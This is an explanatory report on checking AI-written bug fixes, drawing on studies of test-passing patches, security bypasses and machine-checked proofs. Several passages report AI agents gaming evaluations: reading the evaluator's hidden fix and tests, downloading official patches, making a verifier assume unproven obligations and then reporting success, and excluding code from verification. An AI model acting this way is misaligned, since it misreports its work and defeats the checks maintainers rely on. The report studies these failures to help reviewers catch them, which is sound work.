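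A wrong fix can still pass if it fails only on inputs that nobody tried, or if the maintainer is mistaken about the right answer. The step takes negligible computer time. It takes the maintainer perhaps a few minutes when the intended behaviour is documented, and much longer when they have to ask whoever wrote the code. With the invented figures from the break-even example, a two-minute step is worth doing if it lowers the share of wrong fixes that go undetected by at least 0.74 percentage points.

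### Why the maintainer should rerun the evidence

A fix proposal often includes a record of test results. If a language model wrote that record, the model may have misread the output, left out a failure, or described a run that never took place. Wu and colleagues report 23 passes that have this weakness. They state that the AI worker transcribed the results from its own runs and that they didn't rerun the tests.

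Their paper also contains a mismatch that a rerun might resolve. The 11 findings in OpenAI's library were supposed to come with working proofs of concept, but the table of scanned projects lists none for that library. The two counts may come from different runs of the system. Readers can't tell, but they could check within minutes if they had the inputs and commands.

Even if the proposer is honest, leftover files or an unusual library version on their machine may make the patch work there and nowhere else. A proposer who controls the machine can also see or change things that should be off limits. Le and colleagues recreated an early version of their set-up, in which the AI agent had full administrator rights, and gave the agent a different PHP bug. Its first six actions all involved a directory that held, among other things, the official fix and the test that would later be used to judge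 its patch. The agent's edits were identical to the official ones.

They now keep the agent's files and the evaluator's files in separate places and give the agent only what it needs. A maintainer can do something similar by asking for commands and inputs instead of results, and running them on the project's own servers. The build and test scripts should come from the project's existing code, because a patch can alter them. A stranger's patch can contain anything, so it should run in a disposable container, an isolated environment with no passwords and preferably no network access.

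A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. In some runs by Le and colleagues, a hidden feature of the agent software added about two minutes to every command. Anyone looking only at the timeouts would have blamed the model. A useful script therefore reports "could not run" separately from "failed".

### Why edits to tests need their own review

A patch that changes the tests also changes the standard the project judges it by. Someone who submitted the defensive `range()` patch could add a test that expects a `ValueError` from `range(9.9, '0')`, and the whole suite would pass. This can happen without bad intent, because a proposer who misunderstands the function will write the same misunderstanding into the test.

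AI agents often edit tests. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a framework for writing web applications, and rewrote an existing test to cover the fix. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. The two sets of edits conflicted when the evaluation software applied the developers' version, so the software recorded the correct patch as a failure. Le and colleagues found that such conflicts could affect about 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the developers' tests.

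The `--exclude='*.phpt'` option in the commands above does much the same for PHP by leaving out the proposer's changes to test files, so the old tests run against the new code. The maintainer can then review the test changes separately. A new test should fail on the original code and pass with the patch. A change to an existing test's expected result needs more thought, because it implies that the old expectation was wrong. Sometimes it was, but the maintainer has to decide that, because it depends on what the software should do.

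### What makes a step cheap

Much of the human effort goes into working out how to run a step. Le and colleagues gave an AI agent the exact build and test commands for C and C++ projects, and the share of its patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. This made little difference for Go and Rust, where nearly all projects use the same standard commands. The experiment tested only agents, but a person new to a C project also has to work out the commands. A single command that runs the whole check would spare each reviewer that work.

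That command also has to behave the same way on every machine. A pinned environment fixes the exact versions of the program, its libraries and its tools, usually in a container image that anyone can download. Setting one up takes work. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) uses its collection of bugs partly because the collection came with such an environment, and describes building one for the alternatives as a significant undertaking. A project can build the environment once and use it for every proposal, but a proposer who builds one for a single fix may spend longer on it than on the patch.

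The input that triggers a bug should be small and readable. In *SoK*, a survey of tools that repair security flaws, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) note that the triggering input for a security flaw often comes from fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs until one causes trouble, and that such inputs are hard to turn into ordinary tests. Readability seems to help AI agents as well. When Le and colleagues showed an agent a proof of concept written as a short Go program, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. Raw input files for the C and C++ projects made no difference, but on those projects the agent already succeeded 92% of the time and had a crash report that pointed to the fault.

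A small patch also makes the other steps easier. It recompiles quickly, reverts cleanly, and leaves the reviewer fewer changed conditions to test with nearby inputs. If a proposal mixes a two-line repair with a hundred lines of tidying, reverting it removes both, so the check can't show which one stopped the crash.

### Generating reproduction tests from bug reports

Many bug reports describe a fault in words and include nothing a maintainer can run. AI systems can now often write the missing test. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) describes how researchers usually score these systems. The system sees only the bug report and the faulty code, and its test counts as a success if it fails on that code and passes after the researchers apply the developers' own fix.

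*ReProAgent* (2026) reports that its system, also called ReProAgent, had a success rate of 70.3% on SWT-bench-Verified, a widely used set of bugs in Python projects. The best earlier result was 62.4%. The paper's reported improvement over an older tool, Issue2Test, implies that tool's rate was about a third. On a related set, SWT-bench-Lite, ReProAgent's rate was 58.4%. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which covers several programming languages, found a best rate of 57.9%, from Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent framework MOpenHands. The framework matters as well as the model. The best rate with another framework, MSWE-agent, was 40%, from GPT-5.6 Luna.

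A test that passes on the faulty code is easy to spot and discard. *Multi-SWT-Bench* identifies a harder problem for the stronger systems, many of whose tests fail on the faulty code and still fail after the correct fix. Such a test may expect the wrong answer or fail for an unrelated reason, and it would count against a correct patch. At worst, if all of ReProAgent's unsuccessful tests were of this type, a maintainer who rejected every patch that failed its generated test would reject about 30% of correct fixes. In the break-even example, that would shorten the longest worthwhile review by 9 minutes, before counting the benefit of any wrong fixes the tests caught.

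The researchers can recognise a bad test because they have the developers' fix to compare it with. A maintainer has only the proposed patch, and often the same AI system wrote both the patch and the test. For example, a test that expects a `ValueError` from `range(9.9, '0')` fails on the original PHP, which crashes, and passes with the defensive patch, so the test would appear to reproduce the bug properly. The maintainer can still catch the mistake by reading the expected result, which is a single line in a test this short.

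## How often does a fix that passes the tests turn out to be wrong?

In recent studies, between about a quarter and a half of the AI-written fixes that passed the available tests failed a stricter check. The share depends on the AI system and on what counts as wrong. Some of these fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways its developers did not want. Others stopped one attack but let a slightly different one through. Others worked, but a maintainer would have sent them back because of how they were written. These failures have different consequences, so averaging the percentages makes little sense.

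### Fixes that miss what the developers intended

The two PHP `range()` patches stopped the same crash but differed on a legitimate input. Le and colleagues measured how often AI-written patches fail in this way. They collected 112 old, security-relevant bugs from 84 open source projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust. Each bug came with a proof of concept, the project's regression tests, and a developer's test taken from the official fix. They kept a bug only if the official fix passed all of these.

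An AI agent received the bug report, the faulty code and instructions for building and testing it. It did not see the proof of concept or the developer's test. The researchers ran the agent once per bug with each of three Claude models.

| Model | Patches that stopped the crash | Patches that also passed the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 43.7% |
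| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 of 112 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 of 112 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 32.7% |

By this measure, a maintainer who merged every Opus 4.7 patch that stopped the crash would have made a mistake about one time in three. In Le and colleagues' figures, the crash-stopping rate rose by 12.5 percentage points between the oldest model and the newest, and the rate of passing the developers' tests rose by 16.9. Over the whole period, these figures don't support their claim that the models improved much faster at stopping crashes than at passing the developers' tests.

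It is less clear that an apparent success has become more trustworthy. The fall from 43.7% to 32.7% in the last column could plausibly be due to chance, because each model was run only once and each group had about a hundred patches. Opus 4.7 was no longer Anthropic's newest model when the paper came out in October 2026.

Giving an agent better evidence about a crash mostly produces more patches that stop that crash. With the readable proofs of concept for the Go bugs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 16 more crashes, but only 4 more patches passed the developer's test. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed this test rose from 40% to 49%. So if a maintainer gives an agent a proof of concept, a patch that blocks it is weaker evidence of a correct fix.

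Another drawback of testing on old bugs is that their fixes are already public. In a trial run with internet access, an agent used its first four actions for web lookups, and the fourth downloaded the official patch. Another agent searched the project's history for an earlier issue mentioned in the bug report, found a change with the same fix, and copied it almost line for line. Both patches passed every test. Le and colleagues cut off the internet and removed the history for their main experiments, but they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the fixes in training. With a new bug, an agent is less likely to be able to look up the fix or to have seen it in training.

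Published success rates may also rest on weaker checks. In three of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, the only check on a patch is whether a known crashing input still causes a failure. A 90% success rate on such a benchmark is compatible with the 60.7% in the table.

The 112 bugs are not a random sample, because Le and colleagues left out slow-building projects and bugs whose official fix came without a useful test. The collection probably favours well-maintained projects, and the researchers don't claim that their percentages hold elsewhere.

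### Can a developer's test reject a good fix?

A developer's test can reject a good fix because the test checks for one intended behaviour when several may be reasonable. If the developers of the copying function wanted it to copy whatever fits, their test would fail every patch that reports an error instead, even if neither the bug report nor the code showed which behaviour they wanted.

Tests can also be too strict. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a coding benchmark they built with open source maintainers. They point out that tests often require an exact error message or function name, and so reject solutions that differ only in wording. To avoid this, they have a language model adapt the tests to each solution's names and messages before running them.

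Le and colleagues ran the developers' tests essentially as written, so some of the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that failed may be acceptable alternative fixes. They don't estimate how many, but if a quarter were acceptable, the failure rate would fall from 33% to about 25%. Le and colleagues recommend reading the pass rate as a lower bound on quality, though a developer's test covers only a few inputs, so a wrong patch can still pass.

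Experts who read the patches can accept any good solution. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, which compares OpenAI's coding agent Codex with their own system, Kumushi, on 178 memory errors and similar flaws in C and C++ programs. Both systems ran on GPT-5.2. Codex produced 174 patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The researchers then generated variants of each crashing input for 12 hours, and 21 of the patched programs crashed on at least one variant.

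Three raters, all graduate students with experience in software security, examined each of the remaining 153 patches without knowing which system had written it. They judged that 34 treated a symptom and left the underlying defect in place, for example by adding a check just before the line that crashed. Adding the 21 that crashed on a variant gives 55 of 174 patches, or 32%. The same calculation for Kumushi gives 46 of 175, or 26%.

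The Codex figure is close to the 33% for Opus 4.7, but the two measure different things. A patch can treat only a symptom and still behave exactly as the developers want on every input in their test. Raters also have to identify the underlying defect, which experts can disagree about. Still, the two results suggest that the failures Le and colleagues found are not caused only by overly strict tests.

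### Fixes that leave the flaw open to attack

A security fix has to withstand people who are looking for a way around it. The Java library plexus-utils, for example, unpacks archives into a folder. An attacker could name a file in the archive `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "one folder up", and the library would write it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the full path of each file starts with the path of the folder. The check compares characters, so it can't tell a folder from a neighbour with a longer name:

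```
intended folder    /tmp/x/target
reported attack    /tmp/x/escape.txt       blocked
second attack      /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    allowed
```

The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name. Humans wrote both fixes, and the first would have passed a test that reran the original attack.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written patches have gaps like this. It used two AI agents on 101 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 61 Java, C and C++ projects. One agent wrote an attack that exploited the flaw, and the other edited the program until the attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. A separate program, rather than either agent, ran every attack and determined whether it had succeeded. Timeouts and failed builds counted as inconclusive.

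In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked its original attack. After each success, the agents repeated the process, for up to four rounds in total, and the attacker found 68 bypasses. Its success rate didn't fall noticeably as the patches grew stronger. It was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 the fourth.

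Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on bypasses that truly differ from earlier attacks. They told the attacker to find a different route, but their automatic check only ruled out repeats of an earlier command, so some bypasses may be the same attack in a new encoding. The distinction matters little to a maintainer, because a patch that a re-encoded attack can bypass still leaves users exposed. The figure could also understate how many patches are insecure, because the attacker had limited time and may have missed gaps.

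The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was neither new nor among the strongest models. With three other models, the bypass rate was 31%, 35% and 47%. These rates don't rank the models by how well they patch, because the same model wrote the patches and attacked them. A low rate can come from strong patches or a weak attacker. GLM 5.2 had the highest bypass rate, yet its final patches also blocked the most attacks in a separate test.

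The human-written official fixes had gaps too. The researchers searched by hand and found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. They call these candidate gaps because the developers had not confirmed them all, but later official changes closed 14 of them, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. This 40% isn't comparable with the AI agents' 41%, because people searched for the gaps in the official fixes and a model searched for those in the agents' fixes. But since official fixes can have gaps, a maintainer can't assume a patch is complete because it matches what an experienced developer would have written.

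Two reviewers examined patches that had passed all the automatic checks, looking for unintended changes in function, weakened security checks and new risks. They didn't know which model had written each patch. They rejected 26 of the 92 patches by GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 1 of the 99 by Claude Haiku 4.5. A project therefore can't safely assume that one model's failure rate applies to another.

### Turning each bypass into a requirement

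When the attacker found a bypass, Iranmanesh and colleagues added it to the list of attacks that the final patch had to block. To test whether this helped, they wrote 390 more attacks by hand and kept them hidden from the agents. The official fixes block 324 of these. The table shows the average share of hidden attacks that the patches blocked, counting a vulnerability as zero if the system produced no acceptable patch for it.

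| What the patching agent had | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that get past the official fix |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The description and one working attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| The same, with every bypass added to the goal | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Giving the agent a single working attack made little difference, and the small gains in the second row could be chance. In one case it made the result worse, because the agent concentrated on the attack it had seen and closed one route, while the agent with only a description had closed several. Adding the bypasses improved the result for 10 vulnerabilities in the first column and 7 in the second, and didn't lower it for any.

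With the full procedure, 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities got a final patch that blocked every hidden attack the official fix blocks, up from 65 with the description alone. Three of the other 25 had no acceptable patch, and 22 had a patch that still let at least one of those attacks through. Failing to find another bypass is therefore weak evidence that a patch is complete.

The average computing cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. Over the whole set, the increase comes to about $15 for each of the 11 additional vulnerabilities that the patches fully closed by this measure. Most of the improvement on attacks that get past the official fix came from the first round, so a maintainer could get much of it by asking an AI system to attack the patched program once. The maintainer can confirm any attack the system returns by running it.

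### Fixes that work but that maintainers would send back

Maintainers also reject patches for reasons that no attack or test would reveal. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real issues with tests. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes, without being told who or what had written it.

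The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so an AI model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

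The adjustment assumes that the reviewers were equally strict with human and AI patches. They may not have been, because they could have recognised old patches from their own projects or noticed typical AI habits. Most of the human patches they rejected were close to acceptable, and on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a merge.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs of its own, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. As Anthropic's models improved, fewer of their patches failed the tests and more failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Only the first two reasons make a patch wrong in Le and colleagues' sense, so the half that would not be merged includes some patches that are not faulty.

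Each AI system had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after comments. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more round of revision. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. They also worked without the automatic checks a project normally runs, although they knew the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

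The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is weak evidence of how often maintainers would reject patches from current systems. It is better evidence that test results and merge decisions can differ greatly. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the tasks did not vary much in length.

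The maintainers also recorded how long each review took (*r* in the break-even rule) and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves (*w*), but the published results don't include these times. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 16 minutes for a person to judge whether a patch repairs the underlying defect. With the invented figures from the break-even example, if half the proposals are correct, a 16-minute review is worthwhile when the reviewer misses one wrong fix in fifty, but not when the reviewer misses one in ten.

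### Scores for newer models

FrontierCode, a benchmark described by Lu and colleagues, grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them, and it has results for current models. The coding company Cognition makes it with more than 20 open source developers, who write tasks for projects they maintain and spend over 40 hours on each task. They also write the grading criteria in advance and mark some as blocking, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model checks others.

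A blocking criterion can concern design alone. In one task, the AI system had to send all warnings in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there. The patch would pass a test that compares the output, but it fails the maintainer's criterion.

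Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) makes the benchmark harder. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks now include security patches. The benchmark also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, a task may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and the system should find and fix both. The attackers in the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues exploited this kind of omission.

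When the new version launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, and its lower score on the new version reflects harder tasks.

An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a mark that also depends on matters such as style and readability. The average score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. But because no attempt can score more than 100%, the share that passes every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the average. Fable 5.2 averaged 49.1%, so at most 50.9% of its attempts had a fault that the maintainers consider a reason to refuse the change.

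The rejected attempts include those that failed ordinary tests, so the 50.9% figure doesn't measure how often a test-passing fix is wrong. The tasks also cover more than bug repair and are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The failure rate is probably lower for a small fix to a well-understood bug, but the published scores don't show how much lower.

Even the people who set the standard find it hard to apply consistently. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the merged versions, including a security flaw that it reported to the maintainers. A model can therefore fail the benchmark with a patch that a busy project would have accepted.

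### Why the kind of failure matters to a reviewer

The chance that a proposal is correct (*p*) and the damage from merging a wrong one (*L*) in the break-even rule both depend on what "wrong" means. If a maintainer sees only patches that stop the crash and takes the Opus 4.7 result at face value, *p* is 67%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the ten-minute check from the break-even example prevents about 14 minutes of damage on average, so it is worth doing, but not by much.

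An awkward patch that works might take only 90 minutes in total to merge and later rewrite. If half of all proposals had this fault and no other, the same check would prevent little more than a minute of wasted work. Merging the patch and tidying it up later would take less time than checking it, unless the awkwardness builds up over many patches and makes the code harder to understand.

A security patch that leaves the flaw open could do far more damage, because users believe they are safe and attackers can read the patch to see what it misses. If merging one does damage equivalent to 6,000 minutes, and 41% of the patches that block the original attack have a gap, a check with the same effect would prevent more than three hours of damage per patch.

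## Can a fix come with a proof that a machine checks?

A fix can come with a machine-checked proof if somebody has written a specification, which is an exact description of what the code must do. The proof then covers every input that the specification covers, including those that no tester or attacker has tried. AI systems have become good at writing such proofs but are much less reliable at writing specifications, so a maintainer who receives a proof still has to read the specification to see what was proved.

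### What a proof covers

A specification usually contains preconditions, which must hold when a function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. For the string-copying function, leaving aside missing texts and negative values of n, it could look like this:

```
requires  src and dest do not share memory
ensures   result = min(n, length(src), length(dest))
ensures   dest[k] = src[k]      for every k from 0 to result - 1
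ensures   dest[k] is unchanged  for every k from result onwards
```

A program called a verifier turns the code and the specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one. Because a loop can run any number of times, somebody has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and that each round keeps true. Here the invariant would be that every position before `index` already holds the right character. The verifier would reject the `index < 3` patch because of the second line, without anyone having to think of a five-character text.

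Many proofs cover much less than this. One example is a proof that the copying function obeys the buffer-overflow rule from Noller and colleagues, which a patch can add to the loop:

```
-  while (++index < n)
+  while (++index < n && index < length(src) && index < length(dest))
```

The function reads and writes characters only inside the loop, and each round runs only if this condition holds just before it. Since `index` starts at 0 and only grows, every read and write stays inside both arrays. This rules out the overflow for all texts and all values of n.

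But the same argument would still work if the line inside the loop were `dest[index] = src[0]`, and the function would then copy SOF as SSS. It would also pass the three tests, which compare only the number of characters copied. Similarly, a proof that PHP's `range()` never reads a float as a memory address would hold for the defensive patch that rejects `range(9.9, '0')`.

Inferring the right condition is also hard in real programs. Hu and colleagues tested seven repair tools on C and C++ vulnerabilities. The tools that analyze a program's meaning produced better patches than those that learn from examples, but even their plausible patches didn't fix the vulnerabilities and were useful only as an aid to developers.

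### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how someone can safely run a program from a stranger. It calls the person who receives the code the consumer and the person who supplies it the producer.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists what the code may do, such as which memory it may read, and what must be true when the code starts and finishes.
2. The producer writes the code and its loop invariants, and computes a logical formula from them. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
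3. The consumer computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and a small checker confirms each step of the proof.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code without any further safety checks.

The proof serves as a witness, as in certifying algorithms. The consumer has to trust the policy, the program that computes the formula, and the checker, but not the producer. The consumer computes the formula from the received code, so a dishonest producer can't get unsafe code accepted by attaching a proof about some other program. If anyone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the received code is still safe.

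Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed the method for programs that run inside an operating system's core. They tested it on packet filters, which select network packets for an application. Filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language. The policy covered memory safety, so a filter that selected the wrong packets would still have passed the check.

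This division of labour would suit maintainers, because the person who sends the patch does the harder part. But Necula found loop invariants hard to produce in general and doubted that this way of writing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size.

### A study of people fixing bugs with a prover

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, tested whether AI helps people write fixes that a verifier accepts. They gave 25 programmers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which the specification is part of the code. Ten participants could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 had no AI help. All of them could submit fixes to the verifier AutoProof as often as they liked.

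The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. Novice programmers did better with AI, but experienced ones did better without it. On the hardest tasks, the model suggested plausible but wrong fixes. AutoProof rejected them, but some participants still lost time adjusting them without making progress.

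The study provides little evidence about current systems because it used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now long out of date. The groups were also small, and all four volunteers who didn't turn up were in the AI group. Huang and colleagues didn't attempt a detailed statistical analysis.

A specification can itself be wrong. In one task, a program for a 24-hour clock, a precondition allowed the hour to be 24, while another part of the specification required it to be below 24. AutoProof could detect this contradiction, but it would have missed the error if both parts had allowed 24.

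### What AI systems can prove now

By 2026, AI agents could write large proofs with little help. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising agents that wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and the verifier proved 49,280 obligations. Philipp wrote none of the code or proofs. One component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of work for a junior developer. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

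Repairing an existing project is harder because a new fix usually has no specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications and proofs for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and tested how much these helped Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

| What the agent had | Issues whose patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
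| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a great deal, but one the agent wrote itself didn't help. The agent had little trouble with the proofs. When Ma and colleagues also required the fix to verify against the agent's own specification, the pass rate changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. As with tests, an agent can write its misunderstanding of an issue into the specification, and its code will then pass.

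In a separate test, panels of language models examined the agent's specifications and accepted only 56% of them. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue required.

The system that wrote the correct specifications in the table had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which a maintainer doesn't have for a new bug. The experiment therefore shows how much a good specification helps, but not that anyone can get one before the fix exists.

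A precise description in English may provide much of the benefit of a formal specification. With a structured English specification, 97.8% of patches passed the hidden tests, slightly more than with formal specifications. An audit then found that many of these patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, which lowered the rate to 80.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications make up for what tests miss, but the patches in the formal groups didn't go through the same audit. They had to satisfy the specification, which may not cover every difference an auditor could find.

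### What the reviewer still has to read

One of the 500 issues concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The library sometimes cut off the top of a histogram because it computed the chart's bounds from a simplified set of points. Even with the proof for this fix, a reviewer has three things to check.

The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one point. Without the first requirement, a box around a single point would pass, and without the second, an enormous box would. This example is short, but the median specification in the collection has 117 lines, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The fixes change 14 lines on average, so the reviewer may have far more specification than patch to read.

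Missing requirements are hard to notice. Philipp's agents swapped two fields when computing the keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The verifier proved every obligation, and the connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message exchanged with another SSH program failed. The proofs for this module covered only run-time errors such as overflows, so they did not rule out a wrong result, as with the copying function that returns SSS.

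The matplotlib proof assumes that an existing function returns all the points when asked to keep them all. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested such assumptions on many generated inputs but didn't prove them. A precondition is also an assumption. The specification for the copying function excludes texts that share memory, so the proof doesn't apply if a caller passes such texts.

An agent may also add assumptions to get a proof accepted. One of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some obligations, so it made the verifier assume them and reported success. After a rule prohibited this, agents excluded parts of the code from verification in many places. A reviewer should look for such shortcuts, which some tools can list. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean, a widely used proof language, displayed as checked. The proof exploited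 a function that behaved differently in Lean's logic and in its compiled code. Lean's core checker wasn't at fault, and a one-line command showed that the proof relied on the extra assumption that the compiled code was right.

**The proved code has to match the shipped code.** The matplotlib proof is about a program in Lean, but the project ships Python, so someone has to compare the two. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the consumer computes the formula to be proved from the code that will run. Language-model judges accepted the match in 99.3% of the cases they examined for Opus 4.8, but a weaker model did worse. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had a model with 35 billion parameters write both a proved program and a patch for each issue. Before further training, 76.1% of the programs passed verification, but only 59.6% of the patches passed the hidden tests. At least one attempt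 in seven therefore combined a valid proof with a failing patch, even though the model was given the specification. Training raised the best rates to 88.1% for programs and 72.5% for patches.

Code outside the proof can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automated test runs on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program.

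### Does cheap proof remove the obstacle?

The obstacle used to be the effort of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that developers will no longer need to read AI-written code. A model's mistakes in the proof do no harm because the checker rejects them. Kleppmann accepts that writing the specification will become the hard part, but argues that it is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

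Leo de Moura, who leads the development of Lean, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His main example is lean-zip. An AI system proved that decompressing its compressed data returns the original for any input below one gigabyte. This is a strong result about a real file format, but the specification still needs careful reading, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything.

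*The Specification Spectrum* gives the opposing view: to prove a system fully correct, someone must first write a complete and flawless specification of it. This is a good reason to doubt that proofs will replace review, but not a reason to dismiss all proofs, since a proof that a patch can't overflow is useful even if nobody has specified the rest of the program. *SWE-Proof* supports Kleppmann on how much effort proofs take, but gives less reason for optimism about specifications.

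For a single small fix, reading a new specification may well take longer than reading the patch, but a specification that stays in the project can save time on later reviews. If it takes two hours to check and saves 12 minutes per review, then after ten fixes it has saved as much time as it took to check, provided that those fixes leave it unchanged. A maintainer should review changes to the specification separately, like changes to an existing test. *CAPRI* (2026), a system for repairing proofs, automates part of this by recording whether a repair altered protected content.

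### Which projects could use this now

Proofs are most practical for projects that already have a precise specification or that implement a published standard. Amazon has verified Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what, and Microsoft is verifying its encryption library SymCrypt. Encryption, compression and file format parsing are good candidates because their standards define the right output in detail. Even there, reviewers need other checks. For example, encryption code can produce the right output but leak a secret through how long it takes to run, which an ordinary proof of correct output doesn't cover.

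Most projects have no such specification. Their intended behaviour is spread over documentation, tests and developers' memories, and some of it concerns appearance or ease of use. The programming language matters too. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* (2026) counts dozens of incompatible formal models of C, so a proof made with one set of tools may be useless with another. Some changes also give a specification nothing to describe. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger Python tasks, 22 failed with every tool, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code.

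A project without a specification could ask for a narrower proof. For a crash, the contributor could prove that the patched function never crashes and that it returns the same result as before on every input that used to work. The old code serves as most of the specification. This would rule out the `index < 3` patch and the function that returns SSS. It wouldn't rule out the defensive `range()` patch, because `range(9.9, '0')` crashed before, so the old code provides no correct result to compare against.

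## What do reviewers look for, and do explanations help them?

Reviewers look mainly for signs that a patch fixes the fault without breaking anything else, and they prefer patches they can understand. An explanation can help them understand a patch, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. In experiments on mazes and factual claims, explanations helped people catch mistakes when the explanations made an answer much easier to check, but did harm when they only made the answer sound right.

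### What developers said they wanted in 2021

In a 2021 survey of 103 practitioners by Noller and colleagues, 72% would look at no more than five patches, and another 22% would look at up to ten. About 63% would not wait more than an hour for results, understandably, since 82% usually fixed a bug themselves within two hours. The survey predates today's coding agents, so the answers concern tools that produced lists of candidate patches.

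Most also wanted little interaction with the tool. When asked how they would like to work with one, 71 of the 103 described handing over something like a failing test or a bug report and getting patches back. Only three imagined a tool that kept asking them questions.

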